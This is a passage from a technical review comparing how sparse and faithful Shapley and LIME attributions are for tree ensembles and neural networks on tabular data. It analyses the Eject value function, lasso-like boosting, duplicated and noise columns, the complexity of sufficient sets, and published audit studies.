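| Known columns | Marginal or path-dependent value | Eject value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | −1 |
| $x_2$ | −1/2 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1/2 | 0 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | −1 | −1 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 0 | −1 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 0 | 0 |
| all three | −1 | −1 |

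Applying the Shapley formula to the middle column gives scores of −1/2 for $x_1$, −3/4 for $x_2$ and +1/4 for $x_3$. The score for $x_3$ comes from the sets that leave out $x_1$. When $x_1$ is unknown, half of the weight goes down the right branch, where $x_3=1$ raises the output.

*Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) works through a tree of this shape with arbitrary row counts. Its formula for the score of $x_3$ simplifies to the fraction of training rows in the −1 leaf of the other branch, which is one quarter here.

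They consider such scores undesirable when the aim is to explain one prediction, and propose a value function named Eject that rules them out. Eject first gives every internal node a value, the way training does for a leaf. It then follows the row down the tree, stops at the first split on an unknown column and returns the value of that node, so columns off the row's path cannot affect the result. Eject also takes less computation, because it needs only the subsets of columns on the path.

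The last column of the table shows Eject for the same row, assuming that most training rows are class −1 in the left branch and class +1 in the right branch, and that the two classes are equally common overall. Eject gives −1 to $x_1$ and 0 to the other two features. This is as sparse as an attribution can be, but changing $x_2$ from 0 to 1 would flip the output to +1. $x_2$ gets 0 because the left branch's node value is already −1, the same as the final output. If each node held the average of the leaves below it, Eject would give −1/2 to $x_1$, −1/2 to $x_2$ and 0 to $x_3$.

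The off-path scores can be large. Campbell and colleagues trained a random forest of 10,000 trees on 12,770 gene-expression columns from 295 breast cancer patients, and then explained its predictions for 380 others. Some columns that no tree had tested on the way to a patient's prediction got TreeSHAP scores as large as the average over all columns. In an XGBoost model that predicted ten-year survival from 27 columns, TreeSHAP's score for age was roughly 50% larger than Eject's for several patients.

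Whether an off-path score is faithful depends on the test. In the coin example, replacing $x_3$ alone never changes the output for this row, which supports a score of zero. But once $x_1$ changes to 1, $x_3$ determines the output, so tests that replace columns in groups will show an effect. Under either usual rule, more columns can have non-zero scores than appear on the path.

### Different trees for the same function

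Eject's scores depend on the layout of a tree as well as on the function the tree computes, a weakness it shares with path-dependent TreeSHAP. In the earlier example of two correlated coins, if each node holds the average output of its training rows, Eject gives 0.5 to the column at the root and 0.1 to the other.

The pair of trees that Filom and colleagues constructed, for which path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks different columns first, uses two columns that range from −1 to 1. The output is 2.03 if $x_2$ is negative. If $x_2$ is positive, the output is 1 for negative $x_1$ and 2 for positive $x_1$. One tree splits on $x_2$ first and the other on $x_1$ first. After the first split, the variance that remains in the output is 0.160 for one tree and 0.158 for the other, so a small change in the training sample could tip the choice. For the 27% of rows with negative $x_1$ and positive $x_2$, the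 scores work out as follows:

| Tree and rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of the top column |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ at the root, path-dependent | −0.490 | −0.250 | 66% |
| $x_1$ at the root, path-dependent | −0.287 | −0.453 | 61% |
| Either tree, marginal | −0.395 | −0.345 | 53% |

For both trees, as for the coins, the path-dependent rule makes the attribution look sparser than the marginal rule does. The mechanisms in the rest of this section affect the model itself, so they also apply under the marginal rule.

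### Greedy splits and small steps

A training algorithm grows a tree greedily. At each node, it finds the best threshold for every column and splits on the column that reduces the error most. A column that would have reduced the error by 99% as much is not used at that node. If its information overlaps with the chosen column's, splitting on it further down the tree will reduce the error only slightly.

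Boosting also encourages sparsity, which is easiest to see in a linear model. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (Hastie, Taylor et al., 2007) studies a simplified form of boosting in which all coefficients start at zero. Each step finds the column most correlated with the current errors, moves its coefficient by a tiny amount, and updates the errors. Gradient descent instead moves all the coefficients at once, each in proportion to its own slope.

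Suppose three uncorrelated columns on the same scale have least-squares coefficients of 1, 0.1 and 0.05, and training stops when the first coefficient reaches 0.8:

| Method | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Share of column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full least-squares fit | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 87% |
| Small steps, one column at a time | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gradient descent from zero | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 87% |

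The stagewise method has not yet used the second and third columns, because the first still has the largest remaining error. Its coefficients are also those of the lasso, which fits a linear model under a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute coefficients. An L1 penalty shrinks a coefficient with the same force however small it is, so it can reduce the coefficient to exactly zero. The force of an L2 penalty, which applies to the sum of squares, weakens as the coefficient shrinks. Weight decay, which is common in neural network training and shrinks every weight a little at each step, acts like an L2 penalty. In this example, weight decay and early stopping both shrink the three coefficients in the same proportion, so their shares don't change.

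Taking small steps does not always give exactly the lasso solution. Hastie and colleagues prove that, as the steps shrink towards zero, the stagewise method solves a "monotone" version of the lasso. In this version, the model has a positive and a negative copy of each column, and the coefficients on these copies can only grow. The stagewise method and the lasso coincide when the lasso's coefficients never move back towards zero as the limit on the sum of their absolute values loosens. They can differ greatly when columns are correlated.

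A larger gap between this theory and sparse attributions is that the implied L1 penalty limits the total weight on trees, not on the columns of the table. In boosting, each "column" of the linear model is a whole tree, and *Least Angle Regression*, the paper that established the link between the lasso and stagewise fitting, treats the number of possible trees as infinite. If every tree has a single split, each tree uses one column of the table, so a sparse choice of trees tends to mean a sparse choice of columns. But a tree of depth six may test dozens of columns, so a model with few trees can still use many of them.

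### Two copies of one column

The effect of training is clearest when two columns hold the same information. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 0/1 columns that are equal in every row, such as a field that a database stores twice, and let the target be their common value. A tree needs only one split, on either copy. If it splits on $x_1$, a further split on $x_2$ cannot improve the fit.

When the columns $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ that fits the data perfectly with $w_1+w_2=1$ does so however the weight is split between them. Among these solutions, a very small L2 penalty picks $w_1=w_2=1/2$, which has the smallest sum of squares $w_1^2+w_2^2$. Gradient descent from zero reaches the same point without a penalty, because the two weights always have identical gradients and so move together.

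For the row $(1,1)$ with $(0,0)$ as the background, the Shapley values are:

| Model | Function | Scores | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Linear model with the smallest L2 norm | $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$ | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |

With two columns, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.5, so the tree's attribution is the most concentrated possible and the linear model's is the least. Both are faithful. Replacing $x_1$ with 0 lowers the tree's output by 1 and replacing $x_2$ with 0 leaves it unchanged, while replacing either one lowers the linear model's output by 1/2. The models differ only on rows where the copies disagree, and the data contains no such rows.

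The argument about the linear model's slopes also applies to the first layer of an MLP. For any unit, the weights from the two copies receive the same updates, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. An MLP will therefore tend to use both copies.

The tree's attribution is sparse because each split uses only one column. An L1 penalty does not explain this choice, since the weights (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) both have an L1 norm of 1 and the lasso favors neither. When two columns are near-copies, small accidents of the sample may determine which one the tree uses, so retraining can turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), while the L2 solution stays close to (1/2, 1/2). *An update on statistical boosting in biomedicine* (2017) makes a related point about linear models with strongly correlated columns, where the lasso's coefficients tend to change a great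 deal as the penalty varies and boosting's coefficients change less.

### Uninformative columns

Real tables often have columns with almost no information about the target, and a dense model can give these columns most of the attribution while still predicting well. Suppose the target is $x_1$ plus random noise, and the table has 400 other columns of pure noise, all with variance 1. If we fit a linear model by least squares to 10,000 rows, the coefficient of $x_1$ will be close to 1, and chance correlations will give each noise column a coefficient of about 0.01, positive or negative. The noise columns raise the squared prediction error by only about 4%. But the average absolute contribution to a prediction is about 0.8 for $x_1$ and about 0.0065 for each noise column, or 2.6 for all 400. The noise columns therefore receive about three quarters of the attribution, even though the attributions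 are computed exactly.

How readily a training method discards such columns therefore affects sparsity more than accuracy. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tested this in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, when boosted trees were still clearly ahead of neural networks. On classification tables with numerical columns, they removed columns in order of random forest importance, starting with the least important. Removing up to half of the columns barely changed the accuracy of boosted trees but narrowed the gap between them and MLP-type networks. Adding random columns widened the gap.

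Grinsztajn and colleagues attribute the difference to the rotational invariance of MLP training. Rotating the data replaces each column with a mixture of all of them. The first layer of an MLP already takes weighted mixtures of the columns, so training works equally well on rotated data and does not inherently favor the original columns. To ignore a useless column, the network must first learn which direction that column is. The researchers cite a 2004 theorem by Andrew Ng showing that, in the worst case, the number of rows any rotationally invariant method needs grows at least linearly with the number of irrelevant columns. When they rotated their datasets at random, the networks overtook the trees, because a tree can only split on one column at a time and the rotation had mixed the useful columns with the rest.

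Later networks have weakened this result. Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, describe RealMLP, a multilayer perceptron whose additions include a layer that multiplies each column by its own factor $s_i$ before the first ordinary layer. The factors start at 1 and have a higher learning rate than other weights, so training can quickly scale a column up or down. As a result, the network no longer treats columns and mixtures of columns alike. On benchmarks of medium-sized to large tables, RealMLP was competitive with boosted trees. *MultiTab* (2025) found that, when columns far outnumber rows, the best models were networks that use attention between columns.

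TabPFN, the foundation model for tables, shows a similar shift. *TabPFN* (2022), the paper that introduced it, reported that the model and MLPs both lost accuracy as useless columns were added, while LightGBM stayed roughly constant. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) added random columns to a table with two informative ones, expanding it from 4 to 512 columns, and TabPFN's ranking accuracy stayed high and stable. These accuracy results do not establish that the newer networks have sparse attributions, because a model can keep its accuracy while spreading much of its attribution over noise, as the linear example shows.

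### Dense tree ensembles

The duplicated column gives a different result in a random forest. If each split can use only one randomly chosen column, about half of the trees will split on $x_1$ and half on $x_2$, and their average is $\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$. On 0/1 rows this is the same function as the linear model with the smallest L2 norm, so the attribution is again (1/2, 1/2), with a Gini index of 0. In a wider table, if each split can use only 9 randomly chosen columns out of 81, the strongest column is unavailable at about eight of every nine splits, and the trees split on weaker columns instead.

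Boosting libraries can also sample columns. Holzmüller and colleagues tuned default settings for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on 118 datasets, and few of the resulting defaults sample columns. All of them sample rows, which may still spread credit between near-copies of a feature, because a different copy can give the best split in each sample.

Exact zeros also become rare as ensembles grow. Filom and colleagues took apart the models that they had trained on four public datasets without any column sampling. Their XGBoost models had this structure:

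| Dataset | Columns | Trees | Average columns per tree | Average trees per column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ailerons (aircraft control) | 40 | 40 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Online News (article popularity) | 58 | 88 | 17.8 | 27.0 |
| Superconductivity | 81 | 300 | 25.0 | 92.7 |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 28 | 1,000 | 14.7 | 524.9 |

The last column is an average, so it does not give the number of columns that no tree uses. The Ailerons model may well have several unused columns, since its 40 small trees choose a column only about 80 times in total. In the Higgs model, the average column appears in more than half of the trees, and if any column were unused, the others would have to appear in even more on average. Any column that appears in at least one tree can get a small non-zero score for every row. For ensembles of this size, the top columns' share of the total attribution, or the entropy, is more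 informative than a count of zeros.

On the Ailerons data, sparsity also varied widely within one model family, depending on the settings. LightGBM built 50 trees with 11.2 columns per tree on average, and the average column appeared in 14 of them. Its $R^2$ on test rows was only slightly higher than that of the much sparser XGBoost model with two columns per tree (0.83 against 0.80).

### Sparse neural networks

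Training can also make a neural network sparse. Yang, Lindenbaum and Kluger (2021), in *Locally Sparse Neural Networks for Tabular Biomedical Data*, put a gate in front of each column. A second network reads the row and predicts a number $\mu_d$ for each column $d$. The gate is then

$$z_d=\max\bigl(0,\min(1,\;0.5+\mu_d+\epsilon_d)\bigr)$$

where $\epsilon_d$ is random noise during training and zero afterwards. The prediction network receives each column multiplied by its gate. The training loss includes a penalty on the expected number of open gates, and another that encourages similar rows to open similar gates. Most gates settle at 0 or 1.

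On five synthetic problems in which different rows depend on different columns, the neural network LSPIN selected the right columns more accurately than a random forest. Its F1 score, which is 1 if a method selects exactly the right columns, was between 0.86 and 1, while the forest's was between 0.08 and 0.63. LSPIN also predicted more accurately on all five problems. These problems suit a method that selects columns row by row, so the results show what a network can do, but not which family is sparser on typical tables.

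A column whose gate is closed can still have a nonzero Shapley value, because the gating network takes every column as input and replacing that column may open or close the gates of others. Similarly, a column off a row's path in a tree can have a nonzero Shapley value.

An L1 penalty on the weights is a simpler route, but it acts on single weights. In a network with 256 units in its first layer, a column drops out only if all 256 of its weights reach zero. A penalty can also produce sparsity in something other than columns. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) trains an MLP with an L1 penalty and then a sparse autoencoder, an extra layer that rewrites the network's internal signals using few active units. It describes each unit with a short rule, such as a person being unmarried and under 35. On average, a decision used 3.3 active units on a spam dataset and 115 on a forest-cover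 dataset with 54 columns. Rules averaged about two conditions each, so an explanation with 115 rules may well involve most of the columns.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from rows altered to make its error as large as possible, can act as an L1 penalty too. Suppose the alteration can move each column by at most $\epsilon$. In a linear model with weights $w$, the worst alteration moves every column in the harmful direction and shifts the output by

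$$\max_{|\delta_j|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_j w_j\delta_j=\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$$

Keeping this shift small requires a small L1 norm of the weights. The argument is approximate for an MLP with ReLU units, because such a network is linear only within regions of its input space.

A ReLU network can in fact copy a tree ensemble almost exactly. For a threshold $t$ and a small width $\delta$, the difference

$$\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x-t}{\delta}\right)-\text{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x-t}{\delta}-1\right)$$

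is 0 below $t$, 1 above $t+\delta$ and a steep ramp in between. The first layer computes one such step for every split. A leaf at depth $D$ has $D$ conditions, and a second-layer unit adds up their steps, reversed where the condition is "below", and subtracts $D-1$. After the ReLU, this unit is 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 if any of them fails. The output layer multiplies each leaf unit by the leaf's value and adds up all leaves of all trees. The network differs from the ensemble only on rows within $\delta$ of a threshold, and it has zero weights for every column that the trees leave out. Its marginal Shapley values have the same exact zeros, and its other scores can be as close to the ensemble's as desired.

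Tree ensembles can also give dense attributions. A sum of many small trees can approximate a linear function of every column, and its attributions will then be as spread out as the linear model's. If the target depends on all the columns, as in the 40-column synthetic data that Filom and colleagues used for timing, an accurate tree ensemble has to use them all.

Sparsity therefore depends mostly on the data and on how people usually train each family. Greedy splits, small boosting steps and a limited number of leaves concentrate credit on fewer features, while dense first layers, L2 shrinkage and random starting weights spread it out. Changing the training can reverse either tendency. The architecture does determine the starting point, because a tree ensemble begins with no columns and adds them, while an MLP begins with all of them and has to remove the ones it does not need. Theory gives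 the likely direction of the difference under default settings, but we need experiments to measure its size on a given table.

### Small sufficient sets

An attribution's sparsity doesn't determine how many columns are enough to guarantee the prediction. A set of columns is a sufficient reason if holding them at the row's values keeps the predicted class the same whatever values the other columns take. The earlier "all" model outputs 1 if all four of its columns are 1, and the "any" model outputs 1 if at least one of them is. For a row of ones and a background of zeros, each column has a Shapley value of 1/4 in both models, but guaranteeing the output takes all four columns in the "all" model and only one in the "any" model.

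An explainer's top columns therefore do not, in general, form the smallest sufficient set, and that set is hard to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, ICML 2025) classifies the difficulty for ensembles that decide by majority or weighted vote. For a single decision tree, checking whether a given set is sufficient takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the tree's size. But deciding whether the tree has a sufficient set of a given size is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known.

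For an ensemble of trees, even checking a set of columns against every possible way of filling in the others is intractable in the worst case. Finding a small set that passes this check is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, and computer scientists believe $\Sigma_2^P$ is harder than NP. A solver would have to guess a set and then check it. The search is in the same class for a single neural network, so an ensemble of trees has no worst-case advantage on this measure.

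The problems stay just as hard for trees of constant size, but they become easier with fewer trees. For $k$ trees of at most $m$ leaves each, Bassan and colleagues give algorithms that check a set in time of order $m^k$. This is polynomial if $k$ is fixed, and they conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. For 100 trees with eight leaves each, $m^k$ is about $10^{90}$, so the result is useful only for very small ensembles. Finding the smallest set remains NP-hard even for one tree.

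Bassan and colleagues also prove that Shapley values are intractable for ensembles in general. Their result applies to the class chosen by the ensemble's vote. TreeSHAP is fast because it explains the summed score, so it can treat each tree separately and add up the results. This does not work for the class, because the vote compares the sum with a threshold, and after that step the Shapley values of the separate trees no longer add up to those of the ensemble. A fast and exact attribution for a boosted model's score therefore does not guarantee anything about which columns are enough to determine its decision.

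## Experiments on tree ensembles and feed-forward networks

In some studies of explanations for trees and neural networks, researchers know in advance which features matter because they chose a transparent model or generated the data. In others, they use real data and can only measure how the model's output changes when they alter the inputs. Few of these studies were designed to compare model families, so much of the evidence comes from results collected for another purpose.

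### Explaining transparent models

The computation inside a logistic regression or a small decision tree can be read directly, so a tester can check an explainer against it. *Through the looking glass* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) does this with three classes of transparent, or "glass box", models trained on tabular data. It measures internal fidelity, which is how well the explanation matches the model's actual computation, such as the weight on each column or the path through a tree. The more common test, external fidelity, checks only whether the explanation and the model lead to the same prediction, so an explanation can pass it and still credit the wrong columns.

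The experiments covered four explainers: LIME, SHAP, LINDA-BN and ACV. LINDA-BN fits a small Bayesian network, a graph of probabilistic links between columns, to altered copies of the row. ACV searches for the smallest set of columns that keeps the prediction the same with high probability, and uses a random forest as a stand-in for the model.

Each explainer had strengths and weaknesses, and fidelity depended on the column types and on how linear the relation between the columns and the prediction was. Comparisons between model families therefore need caution, because the same explainer may make larger errors on a tree's step function than on a network, or the reverse. The glass-box design cannot measure that difference, since an ensemble of hundreds of trees is no more transparent than an MLP.

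### Known rules in synthetic data

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated 24 tables with two columns each and chose the rules that produce the labels. In half of the tables, the label depends on $x_1$ alone. In the other half, it is the exclusive or of the two columns, so both matter equally. The tables also differ in how strongly the columns correlate and in how many labels are wrong.

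Where only $x_1$ matters and all labels are correct, a single tree and a random forest both predict perfectly. Their built-in importances, which measure how much the splits on each column improve the fit, are quite different:

| Correlation of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Tree: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Forest: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.84, 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.83, 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.61, 0.39 |
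| 1 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.51 |

When the columns are identical, the forest divides the credit almost evenly, as expected from the earlier argument about duplicated columns. Even an unrelated $x_2$ gets 16% of the credit, probably because the forest's random choice of candidate columns forces some splits onto it.

Ayad and colleagues base the correct attributions on the rule, not on the trained model. They set the true importance of $x_2$ equal to its correlation with $x_1$, so two identical columns should get equal credit. This suits the forest but not the tree, which ignores $x_2$, so a faithful explanation of the tree would fail the test. They also found that LIME gave the two columns similar scores even where only $x_1$ mattered, so LIME can make a model that uses a single feature look dense. The study covers trees and forests but no neural networks.

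Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, did include a network. They generated a regression table with six columns, four of them noise, and the target

$$y=x_1\sin(x_1)\log(1+|x_2|)+\varepsilon$$

They then trained a random forest, a support vector machine and an MLP with two hidden layers, and explained each with SHAP and LIME. They were concerned about "explanatory inversion", in which an explainer assigns importance to a column because it correlates with the output, even though the model does not use that column.

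Their faithfulness score, averaged over rows, is

$$F=\frac{\sum_j \phi_j\,\bigl|f(x)-f(x^{-j})\bigr|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}$$

where $x^{-j}$ is the row with column $j$ altered or masked. $F$ is an average of the one-column changes in output, weighted by the attribution scores. It also depends on sparsity. Take the output $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$ at a row of ones, with zeros as the background. The exact scores, 0.7 and 0.3, give $F=0.58$, and a wrong explanation that puts everything on $x_1$ gives 0.7. If the output is instead the average of ten columns, $F$ is 0.1 for any explanation with positive scores. A model that depends on few columns will therefore tend to have a higher $F$, even if the explainer is exact for every model.

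Their second measure, reliance or $R$, is the correlation between the change in a column's score and the change in the output when that column is altered. They treat a high $R$ as a fault, but in an additive model an exact Shapley value changes by as much as the output, so a perfect explanation has an $R$ of 1, the worst possible value. The inversion score combines the two measures as $\sqrt{(R^2+(1-F)^2)/2}$. On the tabular data $R$ never exceeds 0.13, so the inversion score depends mostly on $F$. The last measure, alignment, is the cosine similarity between the attribution and the known importances. Like the answer in the two-column tables, these importances describe the rule and not the model.

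To provoke inversion, Tan and colleagues replaced one of the noise columns, at test time only, with a noisy copy of the target. All values in the table are percentages:

| Model | Explainer | $F$ | $F$, spurious column | Alignment | Alignment, spurious column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 67.3 | 47.3 | 88.6 | 83.3 |
| MLP | SHAP | 64.8 | 41.5 | 88.4 | 83.3 |
| Random forest | LIME | 70.3 | 45.9 | 85.9 | 81.4 |
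| MLP | LIME | 62.9 | 39.5 | 89.1 | 85.2 |

Before the change, the forest's $F$ is 2.5 points higher than the MLP's under SHAP and 7.4 points higher under LIME. The spurious column lowers $F$ by 20 to 24 points for both models. This drop is eight or nine times the gap between the models under SHAP and about three times the gap under LIME, so the input data matters much more here than the choice of model.

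The forest leads in $F$ under both SHAP and LIME, but this may reflect a sparser model rather than a better explanation. In alignment, it is 0.2 points ahead under SHAP but 3.2 points behind under LIME. These figures are all averages over only three random seeds, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

The cause of the drop is also in doubt. Tan and colleagues also explained the MLP with occlusion, which scores each column by the change in output when a baseline value replaces it. If the MLP ignored the spurious column, occlusion would give it a score of zero and $F$ would stay the same. But $F$ fell from 64.2 to 40.7, so unless the two sets of test rows differ in some other way, the MLP's output does respond to the new column. Training may not remove all of a noise column's starting weights, and the new values may lie outside the range the network learned. If the output does respond to the column,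 the explainers' attributions to it were partly correct.

### Boosted trees and networks on real tables

Researchers test attributions on real tables by altering columns, because the correct attributions are unknown. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) built a software library for such tests and ran it on about fifty public datasets. They tested XGBoost at default settings and a neural network with three layers of 128 units. The comparison is closer to like-for-like than most, because they ran the same explainers on both models and, after rescaling the inputs, replaced columns with zero for both.

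They tabulate both models' scores for Diamonds, a table with 43,152 rows and nine columns where the task is regression. XGBoost had an $R^2$ of 0.993 and the network 0.979. The table below has their results for Shapley value sampling, which averages marginal contributions over random orderings of the columns, and for LIME:

| Measure | Better | Shapley: XGBoost | Shapley: network | LIME: XGBoost | LIME: network |
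|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 0.911 | 0.884 | 0.837 | 0.728 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.199 | 0.110 | 0.197 | 0.101 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.079 | 0.078 |
| Infidelity | lower | 0.112 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.101 |
| AUC-TP | lower | 0.321 | 0.204 | 0.322 | 0.232 |
| Gini index | higher is sparser | 0.613 | 0.479 | 0.787 | 0.790 |

AUC-TP is the area under the curve of the model's predictive performance as zeros replace more and more of the top columns.

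The Shapley explanations of XGBoost are clearly sparser than those of the network. KernelSHAP gives the same ordering, with a Gini index of 0.544 for XGBoost and 0.436 for the network. The difference disappears under LIME, because LIME itself limits the number of columns. For XGBoost, LIME was the sparsest of the three explainers on every dataset.

Which family is more faithful depends on the measure. XGBoost scores better on faithfulness correlation and comprehensiveness, while the network scores better on infidelity and AUC-TP. The two are about equal on sufficiency. Under Shapley sampling, the gap in faithfulness correlation is smaller than the variation between the five random seeds.

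Comprehensiveness is nearly twice as high for XGBoost whichever explainer ranks the features, which suggests that the difference comes from the models. The test replaces 30% of the columns, or about three of nine. A diamond's weight and three dimensions carry almost the same information. A network that uses all four, as in the example of duplicated columns, would therefore lose less than a boosted model that relies on one or two. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the Gini results.

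Sithakoul and colleagues also rank the explainers by how often each comes first. With networks, Shapley sampling ranked first on four faithfulness measures for at least 59% of the datasets. These rankings compare explainers on the same model, so they do not show which model family has more faithful explanations. Diamonds also has only nine columns, which leaves little room for the unused columns that make trees sparse on wider tables.

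### How scores vary from row to row

Averages over a test set can hide how attributions vary between rows. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, trained a decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network on three datasets and looked for groups of rows with similar SHAP values. They plotted the SHAP values in two dimensions with UMAP, which places rows with similar values close together.

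Lin and Fukuyama's simulated table has 1,500 rows, ten columns and three classes. The class scores depend mainly on the first two columns, through terms such as $4x_1x_2+4x_1+4x_2$, and these two columns received the most credit in all three models. Lin and Fukuyama describe the other eight columns as noise, but their formula gives each a random coefficient with a standard deviation of 1. On average, these eight columns account for about 5% of the variance in a class score. A faithful attribution of an accurate model should therefore give them small nonzero scores, and an attribution with eight exact zeros would omit their contribution.

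The single tree's SHAP values formed many small clusters, one for each leaf. XGBoost and the network both produced four large clusters, which match the four combinations of signs in the first two columns. XGBoost sums many trees, so its output was smooth enough to look like the network's.

The patterns differed more on a 39-column medical dataset from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. The three models had similar accuracy, between 91% and 93%, and the same dementia rating had the highest attribution in all of them, but the ranking of the other columns differed. XGBoost's SHAP values separated the patients into several subgroups within each diagnosis, while the network's formed a continuous progression from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease.

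This comparison does not show that the models caused the difference, because they used different sets of patients. The trees could handle missing values and used 2,422 patients, while the network used only the 737 with complete records. UMAP can also produce false clusters, as Lin and Fukuyama warn. The study reports no numerical score for sparsity or faithfulness, and its best evidence on sparsity comes from images of handwritten digits, where the attributions for both XGBoost and a convolutional network were spread almost evenly over the pixels.

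### An audit with a reversed scale

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations of models that predict the level of chronic malnutrition in regions of Madagascar. Their table has 253 rows and 83 columns on climate, farming, prices, nutrition and population. The target has four classes, one with only three rows. They trained a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network with three hidden layers on 208 rows. All three models had an AUC above 0.99 on the 45 test rows (1 is a perfect ranking). The audit covered 30 test rows and used TreeSHAP for the tree models, KernelSHAP for the network and LIME for all three.

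To measure fidelity, they replace the top $k$ columns with their means and compute

$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the altered row and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the output barely changes, the fraction is close to 0 and $F_k$ is close to 1. The text gives the opposite reading, that a fidelity near 1 means the top columns "noticeably" shift the prediction. It concludes that LIME's top three columns are important to the network because $F_3$ is 0.984. By the formula, replacing those three columns changed the network's output by only 1.6%.

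Subtracting each published value from 1 gives the average relative change in output:

| Model | Explainer | Top 3 replaced | Top 10 replaced | Top 82 replaced | Top 3 as a share of top 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | SHAP | 38.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 100% |
| XGBoost | LIME | 37.8% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 99% |
| Random forest | SHAP | 14.2% | 20.8% | 24.3% | 58% |
| Random forest | LIME | 12.5% | 18.9% | 24.3% | 51% |
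| Network | SHAP | 16.1% | 26.6% | 26.5% | 61% |
| Network | LIME | 1.6% | 4.3% | 26.6% | 6% |

The table's last column is a rough form of normalised comprehensiveness, since replacing 82 of 83 input columns leaves almost nothing of the row. By this measure, the network with LIME has the worst explanation in the table rather than one of the best. Replacing SHAP's top three columns changed the same network's output ten times as much as replacing LIME's, so LIME missed three influential columns.

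The reversal also affects the audit's Trust Score, the average of fidelity and robustness. Robustness measures how little the attribution scores change under small input noise. Among the six pairs in the table, the network with LIME has the second-highest Trust Score, at 0.81. Replacing $F_k$ with $1-F_k$ lowers its score to 0.43, the lowest of the six, and moves XGBoost with SHAP from third place to first.

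XGBoost's fidelity is 0.620 under SHAP whether the audit replaces three columns or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that a model whose outputs are always close to 0 or 1 changes by a constant fraction regardless of which columns the audit replaces. Two of their own results fit this explanation poorly. The random forest and the network have equally high AUCs, but their outputs keep changing as the audit replaces more columns, at least up to the tenth. They also note, correctly, that overconfidence should push fidelity towards 1 because a saturated output barely moves, yet XGBoost's 0.620 is the lowest value in the table.

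A simpler explanation is that XGBoost depends on three or fewer columns for these rows and that both explainers found them. Once those columns are at their means, the other 80 have no effect, so the curve is flat from $k=3$ onwards. This is an inference from the published numbers, but it has some support. The dataset includes child stunting rates, and stunting (low height for age) is the standard measure of chronic malnutrition in children, so a few splits on one such column might almost recover the class. However, the paper lists rice production, rainfall anomalies and market prices as the columns that consistently rank in the top three, and does not mention stunting there.

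Overconfidence may still explain the size of the change. If each row's output either stays near 1 or drops to near 0, an average change of 38% implies that about 38% of the rows change class when the top columns are set to their means.

Two more tests could distinguish between the explanations. The first is to replace three random columns. If the choice of columns does not matter, the output should again change by 38%, but if XGBoost depends on only three columns, it should usually change very little. The second is to keep the top three columns and replace the other 80, which would show whether those three are enough to preserve the output. The flat curve alone cannot show that, because the other columns might matter only when the top three are away from their means.

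The audit also found that TreeSHAP returned all-zero scores for some rows that XGBoost predicted with near certainty. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to confidence as well, but TreeSHAP scores add up to the row's output minus the average output, so a confident prediction that differs from the average cannot have all-zero scores. The audit may have explained the wrong output, such as the score for the class with three rows, for which the trees may have hardly any splits.

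On the corrected reading, XGBoost has the largest share of its change in the top three columns under both explainers. The network is slightly ahead of the forest under SHAP and far behind it under LIME. Robustness under SHAP is 0.98 for XGBoost, 0.90 for the forest and 0.69 for the network, but the order reverses under LIME, where the values are 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74. KernelSHAP's sampling noise probably explains part of the network's lower robustness under SHAP. Because the audit covers only 30 rows from one small table, it is better evidence about how its formula behaves than about differences between model families.

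### Counting the columns that change a decision

One way to avoid the choice of explainer is to measure sparsity on the model itself. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, define the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) for models that make a yes-or-no decision. They compare a row that gets a positive decision with a reference row that gets a negative one, usually made up of the mean of each numerical column and the most common value of each categorical column. There are two versions:

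- SEV⁺ is the smallest number of columns that must change from the reference's values to the row's values to make the decision positive.
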